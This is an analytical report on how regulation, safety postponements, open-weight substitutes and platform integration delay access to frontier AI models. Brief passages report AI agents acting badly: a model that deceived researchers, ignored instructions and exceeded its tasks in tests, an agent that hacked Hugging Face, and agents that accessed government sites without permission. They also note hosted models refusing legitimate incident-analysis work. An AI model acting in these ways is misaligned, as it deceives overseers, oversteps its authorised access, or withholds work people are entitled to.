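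A model can also cross the threshold after its first release. Suppose its main training run took 7 × 10²⁵ operations and later training took another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, so no report is due. If a later version adds 2 × 10²⁵ more, the total becomes 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version needs a report.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that recent improvements had come largely from better algorithms as well as more compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, Anthropic has been proposing since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

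The lower figure would match the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it could become outdated quickly. As a hypothetical example, if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research. The European Commission can already classify a model below its threshold as having systemic risk, but SB 53 provides no similar power. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and the legislature would then have to enact any change.

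McCandlish cited the Hugging Face hack as an example of an incident that the compute threshold had left unregulated. Even with a lower threshold, OpenAI might not have had to report it. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic damage. Without such harm, an escaped agent counts only if it deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk by doing so.

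### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model

OpenAI postponed the release of a finished model, while Anthropic postponed the start of training for a future one.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's next frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| What the company postponed | Release, expected in October | Start of pretraining, planned for November |
| Reason given | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | More time to improve security and alignment |
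| Length | No new date given | At least six weeks, until January |
| Legal requirement cited | None | None |

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report.

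Beaumont called the decision a delay, but *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Gangwar and Ha, 2026) described it as a cancellation. Later events fit a cancellation better, because OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by 22 November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that this model appears in training data OpenAI's chief scientist published that day. Product makers could have expected the cancelled model in October, so if GPT-6.2 Astra is its replacement, they waited at most 52 days, counting from 1 October. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

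SB 53 could have played a part without anyone mentioning it. If the model was above the compute threshold, OpenAI had to follow its published framework, and releasing a model that failed its own safety standard could have broken the law. The attempts to deceive researchers might also have been a reportable incident, depending on how they arose. The public couldn't easily check, because California keeps individual incident reports out of public records. Its first anonymised summary is due in 2027.

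OpenAI also faced more obvious pressures. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. The announcement about Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Since these pressures could explain the delay, there is little reason to attribute it to SB 53.

Anthropic's postponement had a less immediate effect on customers because it delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current models were unaffected and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects including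 alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended.

The six-week delay to the start of training won't necessarily delay the release by six weeks, although some coverage, including *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), described it as a release delay. Research continues in the meantime, so the model may train more efficiently once the run begins, and some safety work may already be finished. However, Dario Amodei could extend the postponement if he is dissatisfied with progress in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

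IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) mentions a separate decision to postpone some product launches, which customers might notice sooner.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased models, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for waiting. However, the law sets no earliest date for starting training, and Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

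### How long models stay inside the company

The delay was six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. Kaplan's charts offer some evidence of other delays. They include three Claude models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by 4 December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

The August model had therefore gone unreleased for at least three months. Staff may not have used it throughout that time, and Anthropic may never have meant to sell it. It could have been an experiment whose lessons went into a later product.

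California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't require a company to publish the date staff first used a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular publication of three other measurements: how much AI research the company's models perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Adding each model's first day of internal use would let outsiders calculate the delay before release.

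### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Internal use matters partly because developers use their models to improve later ones. In the extreme case, which Amodei calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. To prevent this, he proposes a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

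The developer could still sell the model during that time. A hospital could use it for clinical notes and a software company could build a product on it, as long as neither used it to improve frontier AI. The current product would arrive on time, but the next generation could be late because the developer's researchers would have to keep using older tools.

In an invented example, a developer finishes a model on day 0. Building its successor would take 180 days with older models, but the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, which cuts the time to 120 days. If the researchers wait 60 days before using the new model, they complete a third of the work at the old speed. The remaining two-thirds takes 80 days at the new speed, so the successor is ready on day 140.

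| Wait | Successor ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | None |
| 14 days | Day 125 | 5 days |
| 60 days | Day 140 | 20 days |
| 90 days | Day 150 | 30 days |

If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model makes research *s* times as fast, the successor is delayed by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If research became three times as fast, a 60-day wait would delay the successor by 40 days. The delay to one generation can't exceed the wait, but delays add up over several generations.

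Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. The period starts when training ends, so it can overlap with pre-release tests. If Anthropic had applied it to Mythos Preview, the wait could have ended well before the announcement.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His median estimates are highly uncertain.

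| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so developers could argue that a modest upgrade doesn't count. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Research would continue during the postponement, whereas a waiting period would slow it.

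Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add at most 84 days. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

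The rule would be harder to apply if it covered customers as well as the developer. A company that buys access to Claude might use it both to write ordinary software and to train a competing frontier model. Anthropic would have to distinguish the two uses, perhaps with a filter like the one that weakened some of Fable 5's answers about building competing models. Makers of coding tools could then receive the model on time but have some harmless requests blocked during the wait.

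Two of Amodei's other proposals could delay current products directly. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with the government able to block the release or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as wanting states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. Developers could then have to pass a federal test and still meet the requirements of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

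## How soon open-weight models match restricted ones

When a rule delays or withdraws a model, a product maker loses the model's abilities only until it can use another model that does the same work. If that model is open-weight, the product maker can keep its own copy, which no developer or government can switch off remotely. Open-weight models apparently fall outside the federal pre-release review, so a review that delays a closed model doesn't necessarily delay an open-weight substitute.

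### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group, has twice measured how long open-weight models take, on average, to catch up with restricted ones on its Capabilities Index. Its research overview, *Open-weight models*, gives a separate figure for hacking ability. Raschka (2026) made a newer estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

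| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best models since January 2023 | 3.5 months on average, summarised as 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | 93 days |
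| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo, from Amazon | 177 days |

For its first average, Epoch took each score that both restricted and open-weight models had reached and measured how much later the open-weight models reached it. Epoch counted a statistical tie as a match. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so Epoch treated it as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months.

For the second average, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of those samples. Requiring a higher score outright would have raised the average from four months to six.

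The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew. Epoch had changed its method, and the 90% confidence interval for the first average ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

### A gap worked out by hand

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. The best closed model had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The gap is the time between the two releases:

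20 April 2026 − 18 November 2025 = 153 days, or about five months

Other reasonable comparisons give very different answers for the same model.

| Closed model | Score | Released | Gap to Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the last leading model that Kimi outscored | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the first to outscore Kimi | 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, if Kimi counts as level with everything before it | 155.3 | 5 February 2026 | 74 days |

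The last row is possible because Kimi's score could be several points too high or too low. The published scores don't include the random samples that determine whether Epoch's test would count all those earlier models as ties.

### Why the estimates differ

Open-weight models are further behind at some kinds of work than others. Epoch found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, similar to its figure for cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a somewhat smaller cybersecurity gap than Epoch's. AISI put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. Commey points out that the older range comes from internal tests for which AISI published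 no breakdown by model.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the estimated gap by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and put DeepSeek V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which had come out 9.8 months earlier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and found the same model about level with GPT-4o, which had come out seven and a half months earlier.

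Any single figure also goes out of date quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's API on 23 October 2026, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below the best closed model (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), probably because Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models in November. Dborin's *Prediction* had forecast from the trend that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

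Rules can also distort these figures, because researchers usually count from a closed model's public release. GPT-5.6 had its general release on 9 July, 13 days after its limited release. An open-weight model that matched it on 9 October would appear to be 92 days behind, but 105 days behind if counted from the limited release. The government's request would therefore make open-weight developers look 13 days faster than they were. Models that are never released publicly may be left out of the comparison, which is one reason Epoch thinks its average may understate the gap.

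### Running a model on consumer hardware

Matching a frontier model is easier on a large computer than on one an ordinary person could buy. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In one of the comparisons behind this estimate, a Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, one point above OpenAI's o1 from almost eight months earlier.

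Epoch warned that the real delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also over a year old. A small clinic that wants to keep patient data on its own computer should probably plan for a one-year delay, then test the model on the clinic's notes.

### Which restrictions last long enough

These catch-up times are much longer than most of the interruptions of 2026. GPT-5.6's customers waited 13 days, and Fable 5 was offline for 19. A product maker that began looking for an open-weight equivalent on the first day would almost certainly not have found one before the restricted model became available.

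Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared during the Fable 5 outage and drew praise for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at agent tasks. But Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index and Fable 5 scored 60, so switching to GLM-5.2 would not have replaced what they had lost, though it would have protected them from a second order of the same kind. If Raschka counted Ergo's 177 days back from the day he published, they began on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, so an American open-weight model may have taken about six months to reach Fable 5's level.

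How quickly open-weight models catch up matters more when a restriction has no end date, as with the Mythos models. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before Mythos Preview, and CAISI judged it "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June that withholding the Mythos models no longer served much purpose.

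The argument became stronger in August, when Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It still trailed both on ExploitBench, which also tests whether a model can build an attack, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai first gave access to GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and held back the weights while it finished its safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch was counting it as an open-weight model by mid-October. Open-weight developers can therefore delay their own releases, and a firm waiting for a substitute has to add that delay to the catch-up time.

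### A model of who withholding delays

Commey's economic model, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four policies for a model that could help both attackers and defenders:

- keep it behind controlled access;
- give it to selected defenders first, then publish the parameters;
- publish the parameters immediately, with safeguards;
- publish them with few restrictions.

The comparison depends partly on how quickly different groups could get an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the model. The benefits of access, and the risk of a large one-time loss under controlled access (a break-in at the developer, for example), affect the ranking at least as much. These are some of the variables, with Commey's illustrative starting values:

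| Variable | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| λ for sophisticated attackers | Rate at which they get a substitute | 0.95 a year, an average wait of 1.05 years |
| λ for defenders | The same for security teams and software maintainers | 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years |
| *q* | Ability the model adds | 1.10 for attackers, 0.95 for defenders |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders put protection in place | 2.5 a year, an average of about five months |
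| *m* | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers if anyone can download an unrestricted model | 0.62 |
| *b* | Yearly benefits of access, such as privacy and competition | 0.08 to 0.40, depending on the policy |
| *I* | One-time cost of publishing something nobody can recall | 0.38 to 0.52 |

Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its abilities through distillation or buy access through an intermediary. Opportunistic attackers have few such options and depend on easy public access.

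If the developer publishes the model, the ability that each group gains after *t* years, compared with withholding it, is:

extra ability = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

The second part is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1), then after one year publication has added 0.50 for defenders and 0.39 for sophisticated attackers, who gain less because more of them would have found a substitute anyway. Opportunistic attackers with no other route gain the full 1.00.

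Withholding a model therefore gives sophisticated attackers better access than defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. That doesn't make publishing the better policy, because publishing also helps opportunistic attackers and can't be undone. With the starting values, the best policy is to give defenders the model about 1.7 years before publishing it, though publishing immediately with safeguards is nearly as good.

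Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which values Commey judged reasonable. The share for controlled access ranged from 7.7% with a narrow set of values to 32.3% with a wide one.

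Commey's model also estimates the chance that selected defenders will finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute or the AI model is released to the public. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to partners 63 days before Fable 5 went on sale. At Commey's starting rates, defenders with a head start of that length finish in time about a third of the time. Fable 5's filters kept its most dangerous hacking abilities restricted after that, so the real head start was longer. Even with an unlimited head start, defenders would finish in time only 72% of the time, and a long one helps little if they are slow to install the fixes.

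Ordinary firms hardly appear in the model except through their gains, which are part of *b*. Under controlled access, *b* stays the same no matter how many firms find substitutes. The model may therefore overstate how much a long restriction harms a coding company that can switch to Kimi, and be more accurate for a hospital that can't.

The same formula can estimate how soon a product maker replaces a restricted model. Suppose finding and installing a substitute takes four months on average, which is a rate of three a year. The chance that the maker has one is 10% after 13 days and 95% after a year. At first, then, a restriction affects nearly every firm that wants the model, but if it lasts, the firms still affected are mostly those that have trouble switching.

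### A substitute used during an attack

Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate after an OpenAI agent hacked the company in July 2026. Its security team wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but they refused requests that contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company, as Commey describes.

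GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best closed models, but those models would not do the task. A security company blocked by a filter therefore has to wait only until an open-weight model is good enough for the job, which may be long before one matches the frontier. Hugging Face did not run a controlled comparison, so the case can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model of one's own in reserve.

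### What makes switching difficult

Hosting is the most obvious obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), about 90 times as many as the largest models in Epoch's consumer-hardware comparison. Moonshot recommended at least 64 accelerators for its slightly smaller predecessor. If each cost $3 an hour to rent (an invented price), 64 would cost about $4,600 a day. At Moonshot's API price of $10 per million output tokens, the same money would buy about 460 million tokens, far more than a small firm is likely to need in a day.

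Most small firms would therefore find it cheaper to pay another company to run the model. That brings back some of the original risk, because that company can also withdraw the model. The risk is smaller if several companies offer it. Epoch's data include Chinese models run by independent hosts such as Fireworks and Together, so a product maker could switch hosts without changing models.

Some public bodies and companies have procurement rules that exclude Chinese models. On Raschka's figures, a product maker that sells to them and uses open-weight models is about six months behind the frontier instead of three. Running a Chinese model on American computers would keep customer data away from its developer but might not satisfy a rule based on the model's origin.

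A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model also takes over maintenance and much of the safety work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Hugging Face's security team benefited from a model that did not refuse, but the maker of a homework app would have to add its own safety filter. The app maker might also receive less documentation because of the EU AI Act's open-source exemption.

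Public benchmark scores can make an open-weight substitute look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. A product maker's own tasks are more like a private benchmark, so eight to ten months is probably the safer estimate for planning.

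High scores don't guarantee useful work from closed models either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two that led its Capabilities Index, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Open-weight models can most easily replace restricted ones in work that doesn't need the best model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, notes that costs fall sharply once an open-weight model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects open-weight models to spread mainly in repetitive automation. A firm that sorts invoices could switch to one and be little affected by the next restriction on a frontier model, but a firm that sells what only the newest model can do would have no substitute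 for several months.

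## Coding tools and cloud platforms

Coding assistants often offer a new frontier model the day it comes out, but cloud platforms have sometimes taken much longer. GPT-5.4 reached Amazon's cloud at least 88 days after its release, largely because of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. For five frontier models released between November 2025 and July 2026, no integration delay has a documented regulatory cause. Researchers know much less about how soon customers start using a model once they can select it.

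### How soon five models arrived

The table covers GitHub Copilot and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For GPT-5.5, general availability means the API release, which came a day after ChatGPT users got the model.

| Model | General availability | GitHub Copilot | Cloud platforms | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Preview 24 November; full release 18 December | Microsoft: preview by 4 December | 24 days |
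| GPT-5.4 | By 5 March 2026 | 5 March | Amazon: 1 June | At least 88 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 24 April | Microsoft: 24 April; Amazon: 1 June | 38 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June | Amazon, Google and Microsoft: 9 June | None |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July | Microsoft: 9 July | None |

The delay for Opus 4.5 depends on what counts as arrival. GitHub (2025) offered a preview on the first day, but only in some versions of Copilot. Users of Xcode, Apple's programming software, waited nine days for the release described in GitHub's *Claude Opus 4.5 is now available in Visual Studio* (2025). Companies that don't allow preview software waited 24 days, until GitHub (2025) made the model generally available. Microsoft's cloud also began with a preview, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Claude Opus 4.5 Lands in GitHub Copilot for Visual Studio* (2025).

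GitHub skipped the preview for the 2026 models. It released GPT-5.4 directly to business customers and in several code editors at once (GitHub, 2026). But only the first users got the models without delay, because GitHub rolls models out gradually. GPT-5.6 Sol was also not available on Copilot's cheaper Pro plan.

GitHub can add models to Copilot quickly because users choose from a menu, so a new model doesn't have to replace the one a customer already uses. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) describes how Copilot began with a single OpenAI model, Codex, and later let users select among several. GitHub must also have had early access to most of these models, because it published its own test results on the day it released them. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, and a small product maker might not get the same early access.

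Cursor's dates for adding new models are harder to establish. Its chief executive had tried GPT-5.5 before the launch, but that doesn't show when customers could select it.

Because Copilot had no integration delay of its own, its customers waited the full 13 days of the GPT-5.6 hold. They also lost access to Fable 5 on the day Anthropic withdrew it.

### Why Amazon's customers waited for OpenAI's models

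OpenAI revised its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft about a month before its models reached Amazon, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 there to 1 June.

If the contract was revised around 1 May, exclusivity covered about 57 days of GPT-5.4's 88-day delay but only about 7 days of GPT-5.5's 38-day delay. Technical and commercial preparation probably took up the remaining month in each case. The contract may have caused some of that delay too, since the companies had less reason to prepare while Amazon could not sell the models.

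Companies could buy GPT-5.5 from OpenAI or Microsoft on 24 April (Microsoft, 2026), so the wait mattered mainly to firms tied to Amazon. Large customers often commit to spending a certain amount with one cloud provider, and money spent on GPT-5.5 elsewhere would not have counted towards a commitment to Amazon. OpenAI said that getting models through a firm's existing security, procurement and billing procedures was one of the biggest barriers to adoption. It had an interest in promoting the new sales channel, but a purchasing department that has already approved Amazon does have less to check.

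The 88-day wait was nearly seven times as long as the GPT-5.6 hold and longer than the 71 days Europeans waited for the Claude web app in 2024. Attributing every late arrival to regulation would be badly wrong in this case.

### Where customers' data goes

Some companies can use a model only if it processes their data in a particular region. The GDPR restricts transfers of data out of the EU, though it doesn't generally require companies to keep data there, and a company may also have promised its customers that it will process their data in Europe. Companies that need regional processing could wait longer for a new model than the table shows.

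According to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*, OpenAI's models on Amazon ran only in the United States at launch, with GPT-5.5 in a single region. A German firm that needed its data processed in Europe therefore could not use them through Amazon on 1 June, even though GPT-5.5 was generally available.

Microsoft offered GPT-5.6 from the day it launched in its Data Zones, which keep data processing within a group of regions (Microsoft, 2026). It opened a new zone for Asia and the Pacific the same day. Customers covered by these zones could adopt the model without waiting for a separate regional release.

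Amazon offered Fable 5 in Stockholm at launch and in Ireland after the model's return in July. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* pages each list a route that keeps requests within the United States and another that can send them anywhere in the world, but none that keeps them within the EU. A second interface has a separate address for each region, so a European customer could apparently still choose Ireland.

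Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 also applied on Amazon's platform, and people might review the stored data. AWS warned that this data would leave its security boundary, so choosing a European server did not determine where the data ended up. A company with a strict data-location policy might therefore have had to reject the model. The rule was Anthropic's own, though data protection law may have made it harder for some customers to accept.

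### Who can select a new model

Business administrators had to turn on each new Copilot model themselves until late August 2026. GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that new models would be on by default, and gave administrators 28 days to opt out. It introduced the change between 26 August and 1 September (*Global model policy generally available*, 2026).

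The new default excludes open-weight models and models that require data retention, so a company that wants Kimi as a backup still needs an administrator to enable it in advance.

Because of the exclusions, two frontier models soon had opposite default settings in Copilot. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the same day as AWS (2026), but left it off for business customers because of Anthropic's storage rule. GitHub (2026) added GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, one day after OpenAI began its limited release, and turned it on automatically. If an administrator did nothing that week, the company's staff got Astra but not Fable. Both models reached Copilot promptly, but the storage rule, a safety measure, made Fable harder to adopt.

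GitHub offers some large customers an exemption from data retention for Fable until the end of 2026. GitHub must approve the company, and an administrator must then turn the model on. After 2026, these customers will need Anthropic's new monitoring system, which can let them keep the data in their own storage under their own encryption keys.

Companies can also let Copilot choose the model. Since July, administrators have been able to make automatic selection the default for new conversations, according to GitHub's *Enterprises can default to auto model selection* (2026). Employees can still pick a different model, but those who don't may start using a new one without noticing.

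### How quickly programmers adopted coding tools

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. This delay applies to a type of product, so it doesn't mean that programmers take that long to try each new model.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* cites a 2023 survey in which 56% of professional developers reported using Copilot, which went on general sale in 2022. That seems high for such a new product, and the figure may cover only people who already used some AI tool. By late 2025, just over half of developers reported using AI tools every day, according to the capabilities update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, but most said they did not use coding agents.

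Coding agents appeared only in 2024 and were little used before spring 2025, but they then spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of GitHub projects by Romain Robbes and colleagues, estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of projects had adopted them by 21 February 2026. The researchers suspect that they missed many AI-assisted changes, so actual use may have been higher.

The surveys count people and the GitHub study counts projects, so the figures don't form a single trend. They also don't show which models people used or how soon people switched when a better one came out.

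### Why companies stay on older models

One reason is that reviewing a new model takes time. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) promised to keep GPT-5.3-Codex available to business customers for 12 months from its launch, to give them a stable model for internal security and safety reviews. OpenAI released at least three newer generations during that period.

Suppose a bank takes 90 days (a hypothetical figure) to review a model and started reviewing GPT-5.4 on 5 March. It would have finished on 3 June, 40 days after GPT-5.5 became available and five weeks before GPT-5.6 came out. If the bank had restarted its review for every release, it would still not have put a model into use by the time GPT-5.6 arrived.

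GitHub also chooses a "base model" for organisations that haven't approved any others. Until 17 May 2026, this was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. Its replacement, GPT-5.3-Codex, was 101 days old and two generations behind GPT-5.5. These organisations could have had a very old model even though the product offered the newest one on the day it was released.

Price is another reason to wait. Under Copilot's earlier billing system, a request to GPT-4.1 was free, a request to GPT-5.3-Codex used one unit of the customer's allowance, and a request to GPT-5.5 used 7.5 units. An allowance of 300 units therefore covered only 40 requests to GPT-5.5. Copilot now charges the model developers' list prices.

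GPT-5.5 also cost twice as much as its predecessor in the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5* (2026). OpenAI argued that the model needed fewer tokens for the same work. A company that cares only about cost would gain from switching only if the new model used less than half as many tokens.

GitHub uses an older, cheaper model itself. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces its account of how Copilot checks proposed code changes for bugs. Customers can choose among three levels:

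| Level | Models that look for bugs | Median cost per review | Real problems found | Reported problems that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four copies of GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.19 | 57% | 69% |
| Balanced | Three copies of GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.18 | 61% | 75% |
| Max | Four copies of GPT-6.1 Sol, two of Claude Opus 5.5 and two of GPT-6 Astra | $7.90 | 67% | 73% |

GitHub found that several cheap reviewers often do better than one expensive reviewer at the same total price. If one reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of *n* independent reviewers finds it is:

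chance of finding the bug = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.6, two reviewers find the bug 84% of the time and three find it 94% of the time. Copies of the same model are likely to miss some of the same bugs, so the real gain is smaller. Even so, Lite finds 57% of problems for about a fortieth of the median cost of Max. At GitHub's average costs, a company with 1,000 reviews a month would pay $270 for Lite and $9,270 for Max.

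OpenAI had released a newer Luna model by the time GitHub described this system on 30 November. GitHub may have kept the older one because of timing as well as price. It designed Lite in experiments between 16 September and 7 October, and the newer Luna came out around 22 September, after those experiments had begun.

The same work shows that same-day arrival is typical only of model menus. GPT-6.1 Sol came out in late September, and GitHub announced the finished review levels about two months later. In between, GitHub had to decide how many copies of the model to use, how to combine their findings and what to charge. Its experiments for the Lite and Balanced levels involved 1.4 million proposed code changes, far more than a small product maker could test.

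Bengio and colleagues list limited technical expertise, inadequate computing infrastructure and the cost of integration among the reasons smaller firms adopt AI slowly. A small firm may also lack a lawyer to check new terms. For example, GitHub treats an administrator who turns on Fable 5.1 in Copilot as having accepted Anthropic's data retention.

### When a model is retired

A company can't postpone switching models forever, because AI developers eventually stop running old ones. On 30 November 2026, GitHub removed the fast version of Claude Opus 4.8 from Copilot after Anthropic ended access to it. OpenAI was still comparing its models with Opus 4.7 in late April, so the fast version of 4.8 had probably been available for at most about seven months.

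GitHub recommended the latest Opus model instead and turned it on automatically for most business customers. Those that had opted out of automatic enablement had to approve it themselves. Every business customer had to update any software that still named the old model, and a careful one would also have tested whether its existing instructions worked as well with the new model.

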